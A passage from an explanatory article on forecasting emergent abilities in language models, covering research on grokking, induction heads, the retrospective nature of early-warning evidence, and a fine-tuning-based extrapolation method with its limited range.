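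Explanations of particular mechanisms have produced more specific predictions. Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between memorising and a general method that becomes more efficient when there is enough data. This implied that a network that had already learned the general method would lose it if training continued on a much smaller set of examples, and their experiment confirmed the prediction.

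Catherine Olsson and colleagues ran a similar experiment on induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current text and predict that the same continuation will follow. These heads normally need two layers, one to record what came before each token and another to use that record. When the researchers built the first step into the network, single-layer models developed an ability to learn from context that they otherwise lack. In deeper models, the ability appeared earlier in training than usual.

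Neither experiment forecast a new ability in a full-sized language model. Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all the evidence for early warning signs is retrospective. Researchers study a finished model, find the mechanism, and trace it back through earlier checkpoints. Baherwani's experiment has the same limitation, because it takes the attention patterns from a checkpoint that can already do the task.

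Charlie Snell and colleagues developed a method for predicting when an ability will appear. They give small models extra training on the task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They then measure how this shift depends on the amount of extra training and extrapolate to zero extra training to estimate when the ability will appear without it. Using only small models, they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That is useful for a developer planning a modest increase in scale. But the two larger GPT-3 models in the addition example differed about thirteen times in computation, so that jump would have been outside the method's range.
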